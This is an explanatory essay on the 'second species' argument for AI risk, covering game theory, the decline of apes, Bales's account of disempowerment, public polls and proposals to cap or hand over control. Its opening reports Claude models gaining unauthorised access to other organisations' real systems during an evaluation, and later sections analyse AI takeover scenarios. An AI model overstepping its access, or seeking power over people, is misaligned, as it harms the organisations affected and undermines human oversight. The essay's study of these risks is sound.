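Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told during an evaluation that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. Models that believed this may have been more willing to act as they did. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so such incidents seem to be rare, though most of those transcripts gave the model no similar opportunity. Anthropic had already raised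 its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, because recent disclosures had made it less certain.

### Coexistence between unequals

AI Impacts lists a counterargument that applies even if AIs have goals that conflict with human ones and are strong enough to win. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today, but they don't wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent.

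This argument gives some reason to doubt that AI would cause human extinction, although colonisation did destroy some peoples. It gives less reason to think humans would keep control, because many countries spent generations under foreign rule before they regained independence. The reasons they regained it may not apply to AI. Colonised peoples could acquire the weapons and forms of organisation that had given their rulers an advantage, empires became expensive to hold, and many people in the ruling countries came to think that empire was wrong. If AIs kept improving, humans would have trouble catching up. They might have to depend on the AIs finding them too much effort to control, or coming to care about them.

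Species of unequal power can also coexist without fighting. In parts of Africa, wild birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests, where the people take the honey and the birds eat the wax. Many mammals avoid humans by becoming more active at night. Humans are indifferent to most beetles. These arrangements last only while the weaker side is useful, has somewhere to retreat to, or lives on something the stronger side doesn't want. Horses were useful for thousands of years, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, as engines took over their work.

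Game theory gives a further reason for restraint. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the Hawk–Dove game, a close relative of Chicken, in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. Two rivals want the same resource. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. Suppose the resource is worth 4, losing a fight subtracts 10 from a rival's payoff, and the rivals are equally strong. The table shows the average payoff to the side whose move is on the left.

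| | Rival plays Hawk | Rival plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, for an average of −3. In a population full of Hawks, it is therefore better to back down than to fight. With these numbers, the population settles at 40% Hawks, where both strategies average 1.2.

This restraint depends on the rivals being about equally strong. If one side wins nine fights in ten, it can expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 from fighting a Hawk, so it should play Hawk whatever the other side does. The weaker side can expect 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.6 from a fight, so it should give way. The stronger side then takes the whole resource without a fight. With these payoffs, this happens once the stronger side would win more than about 71% of fights. Humans could therefore lose everything that AIs wanted even if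 AIs never attacked anyone.

### The position of the apes

The other apes have survived human dominance so far, so the comparison behind the second species argument doesn't by itself imply human extinction, but it doesn't imply that humans would be safe either. The International Union for Conservation of Nature classes chimpanzees as endangered and estimates that between about 170,000 and 300,000 remain in the wild, with numbers falling. Western lowland gorillas, by far the most numerous kind of gorilla, numbered about 316,000 in 2018 but were declining by about 2.7% a year, a rate that halves the population roughly every 25 years. The main causes are hunting, disease and the loss of forest.

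Mountain gorillas have done much better. In the Virunga mountains, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, their number rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 in 2016. Including a second population in Uganda, there are now more than 1,000. Rangers guard them, vets treat them and tourists pay to see them. Their numbers grew because people decided to protect them, not because the gorillas became more capable, and people could decide to stop.

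The apes' prospects depend on whether humans happen to care about them and what else humans want from the same land. Ngo and Russell fear something similar for humanity, except that people, unlike apes, get to design the AI systems they might compete with.

### Gaining power and losing it

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) separates AIs gaining power from humans losing it, which arguments about AI takeover often treat as one event. Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, but patients gain too. Power over others, however, requires that someone be subject to it. Instrumental convergence gives AIs a reason to seek the power to do things, but this doesn't by itself explain why humans would lose out.

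Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means that AIs have illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves from day to day. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Laboratory chimpanzees are dominated, while wild chimpanzees whose forest disappears are closer to being incapacitated. Apes also have no say in the course of civilisation, but they never had one, so the parallel with disenfranchisement is weaker.

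Humans could lose out if AIs sought power over them, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this requires a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. The AIs must be strong enough to overpower humans, but not so strong that human labour is worthless to them and human resistance harmless. It is unclear whether any AI would ever be in that zone. Even if one were, force might not be its best option. Countries often trade for what they could try to seize, because war harms even the winner. Humans could also retaliate with the help of AIs they still controlled, so this would be a Hawk–Dove game with fairly even sides.

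Alternatively, AIs could take or use up resources that people need, even if humans were neither useful nor threatening. The apes are a better precedent for this. They are far outside the Goldilocks zone, since humans neither depend on their labour nor fear them, yet most ape populations are shrinking.

How bad this would be for humans depends on the scale of the AIs' goals. An AI with a limited goal needs limited resources, although many such AIs might together use a lot. An AI with a goal it could always achieve more fully with more resources has a reason to take nearly everything. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AIs are far more capable than humans and have goals of this second kind, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He guesses that AIs will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to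 reduce the risk.

In an intermediate outcome, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs control the rest of the galaxy. The AIs might permit this because they cared about people a little, or because taking the Earth would not be worth the damage human weapons could do. People could live well and still have no influence over most of what happened. Bales does not try to settle whether that would be bad. Someone who values only human welfare might be content with it, but someone who thinks humanity should direct its own future, or who expects the AIs to waste the galaxy, would see an enormous loss. Even the first person would have to ask how long the arrangement could last, because if it rested on human weapons, it would end when the AIs found a defence against them.

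## How the argument is used in public debate

Distinctions like Bales's seldom come up in public debate, where the second species argument usually takes up a sentence or two. Its brevity is much of its appeal. Carlsmith calls it the most succinct argument for AI risk, and often uses a line such as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans" when he has only two sentences to explain the subject. Listeners don't need to know about computers to follow it, because they already know roughly how things turned out for chimpanzees and can infer the risk from AI.

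A line that short has to leave out most of Ngo's premises. People can find it convincing without asking what AIs would want, or whether individual intelligence put humans in charge. They may also miss the assumption Narayanan and Kapoor object to, that AI is a rival to humans rather than a tool. Carlsmith acknowledges these gaps and refers readers who want more rigour to a longer argument.

Carlsmith also regrets that the comparison presents a new kind of mind only as a threat, when meeting one could be a time for "wonder and dialogue". He wants people to see AIs as possible fellow creatures, and not just as tools or competitors. But he is wary of sentimentality, and one of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and often spoke of his love for them, until a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was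 right to approach the bears as fellow creatures, though they did not return the feeling. AIs may be harder to read than bears, because developers train them to seem human and they may have reasons to seem more human than they are.

### One comparison, several remedies

Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, used the comparison in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", which the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) quotes at length. (AI Impacts' wiki dates the post to 2015.) Altman wrote that if two species both want to be the dominant one, "they are going to have conflict". He proposed that humans and machines become one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

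Altman's version assumes that AIs would want to be dominant. LeCun denies this, predicting that humans will remain the "apex species". Altman's remedy, merging with AI, is also vague. In the passage AI Impacts quotes, merging could mean putting electrodes in people's brains or just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". A critic in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that friendship with a chatbot isn't a merger. Friends remain separate parties and can still compete for the same thing.

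Russell instead wants to rebuild AI on a new foundation, so that a system starts out uncertain about what people want and is designed to help them get it. In a 2023 interview with CNN, he described a misaligned AI as humanity's opponent in a chess match and asked how people could keep power forever over systems more powerful than themselves. He cited estimates that fewer than 100 people were working on his proposed approach, while tens of billions of dollars went into the older one of giving machines fixed objectives.

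Stuart Russell was still using the gorilla problem in his public case in December 2025, when it headed the list of topics for *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. Machine-written notes on the episode by StationLM quote him as calling intelligence "the single most important factor to control planet Earth". This form of the argument is the most vulnerable to the objection that culture, rather than intelligence, put humans in control. That weakness doesn't seem to have limited his audience. According to a profile in Air Mail, everyone from Donald Trump to Xi Jinping is hearing his warnings.

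Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has changed his mind about how to prevent AI from disempowering humans. In October 2023 he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that he expected humans to become the second most intelligent beings on the planet (Fortune, 2023). In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that a mother and her baby are an exception to the rule that the more intelligent side is in control. He concluded that developers should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it something like a mother's concern for her child (Fortune, 2025). In an interview with Zhao (2025) that December, he said he had held this view for only a few months.

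A columnist for TechCentral.ie calls the mother and baby metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. It is also an imperfect example of control. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats, and it gets its way only because she cares about it. Humans in that position might be safe and happy, but they would not be deciding their own future. Babies also grow up and eventually make those decisions themselves. The metaphor is also not the only example of the less intelligent directing the more intelligent, if LeCun is right that politicians and business leaders often direct staff more intelligent than they are.

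*Are We Their Chimps?*, an online essay, argues that the ape comparison is reassuring. It claims that a superintelligent AI with enough knowledge would recognise humans as its forerunners, much as people feel some kinship with chimpanzees, and would want to preserve them. One commenter replied that "chimps don't have a lot of rights". The essayist answered with the example of Jane Goodall, the primatologist who spent her life defending them. Another commenter noted that most people, including very intelligent ones, care far more about other things and will sacrifice chimpanzees' welfare to get them. The decline in wild chimpanzee numbers supports the commenters. Goodall's example shows that a more intelligent being can care about a less intelligent one, but the chimpanzees needed many more people to share her view.

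Others compare AI to a new species for quite different ends, so the comparison evidently doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. In a 2024 TED talk, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested thinking of AI as something like a new "digital species". He used the phrase mostly as an invitation, predicting that people would come to see AIs as companions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe intelligence as humanity's special power and call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

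### The message from space

Russell's story of the message from aliens often accompanies the ape comparison. The comparison is meant to make loss of control seem likely, while the story is meant to show that people should prepare even if they doubt it will happen. Ngo uses the story to separate how likely the second species argument is to be right from how seriously to take it. He observes that people who disagree sharply about how seriously to take the argument often don't disagree much about how likely it is to be right. For example, two people might both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but one concludes that things will probably be fine, while the other thinks a one-in-ten chance of losing the future should be among the world's top priorities.

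The alien story is a good reason to study the problem. It is less helpful in deciding what else to do, because people can choose not to build an AI but could not cancel the aliens' visit. Choosing not to build one would have serious downsides, so the probability of disempowerment matters again. A reader of the AI Impacts list argued similarly that a credible threat is worth working hard on even if it is unlikely, but that a near certainty would call for drastic measures soon.

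Ngo's second reason for warning against stretching the case to probabilities far below 1% is that most AI safety researchers consider the risk much higher. Someone who says that even a minute chance of extinction justifies these researchers' work is therefore giving a reason that most of them don't rely on.

### Persuasion and public opinion

The comparison is clearly popular, but it is much harder to tell whether it changes anyone's mind. AI Impacts attached polls to its list of ten arguments and asked readers how they felt about each. The respondents were whoever happened to read the list, not a sample of experts, and many had probably already thought about AI risk. Some readers reported that they could not vote. One complained that the list did not make clear whether an argument was supposed to show that catastrophe was possible or that it was likely. This reader assumed it meant likely,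 and so often voted no. Another reader with the same beliefs could have assumed it meant possible and voted yes.

One commenter suggested asking what probability of catastrophe each of the ten arguments would justify if it were the only one a person had seen. That would be an improvement, but people who have read all ten can't easily forget the other nine. A better test would show each argument to a different, randomly chosen group, show none to another group, and compare the groups' answers. Asking again a few weeks later would also help, since people may soon forget a vivid image or may remember nothing else.

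Polls show widespread public concern about AI but not what caused it. In September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"), according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). Roser, who compared five surveys for Our World in Data, cautions that small changes in wording can shift the answers considerably. A person could also be very concerned about this danger while thinking it very unlikely, so the answers don't measure how likely people think it is.

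Other answers in the same poll suggest that the second species argument is not the main influence. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose humans (52%) than AI agents (33%), though the argument is about the agents. The pollsters also note that the survey followed recent warnings about rogue AI agents, so even the 33% may have been responding to the news rather than the argument.

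Believing in the danger also doesn't necessarily change people's priorities. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters a few months earlier, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two. Perhaps they thought extinction was far off, thought voting would make no difference, or had not thought much about their answer. Campaigners who want political action need to do more than convince people that AI is dangerous.

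### Limits and handovers

Some policy proposals use the species comparison openly. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre asks governments to keep AI as a tool and prevent it from becoming "a new species that replaces and eventually supplants us". He would close the "gates" to AI that is all three of smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. This targets Ngo's first two premises, superintelligence and agency, but would still allow very capable systems that lack one of the three properties.

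On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called on AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Under their plan, described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

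This is very close to the worry in "The Merge", but the case for the limits, as Constantin reports it, doesn't depend on comparing species. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that announced the plan, opens with human empowerment, individual agency and freedom. These values are easier to defend in public because a reader can want people to stay in control without deciding whether AI resembles a species.

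Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity also has an important limitation if Ngo is right about how AIs would gain power, because a million copies of a model working together would have the same score as one copy working alone.

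Five days earlier, a dispute had broken out over whether people should voluntarily hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI.

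Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that people would want to hand some life-critical decisions to AI, but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. He called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Suleyman sided with him, according to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

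Nobody in Mills's account mentions apes, but two people make related points. Elon Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors", an image similar to Butler's from 1863. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, cited the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth, and said that this dominion did not extend to robots or agents.

The dispute has more in common with another entry on AI Impacts' list, "loss of control via inferiority". In that argument, AIs become much better than people at making decisions, so people let them make most decisions, and humanity loses control of the future even though no AI tried to take it. This could happen with aligned AIs, so good evidence that AIs were trustworthy would make people more likely to hand over control. AI Impacts offers two replies: people already use software far superior to them at particular tasks without losing power to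 it, and they could make AIs compete for their business, as companies do. Both replies assume that people can still tell when an AI is serving them badly and switch to another. A person who takes a navigation app's advice can do both, but this would be much harder for a society that had let AIs run its hospitals and economy for a generation.
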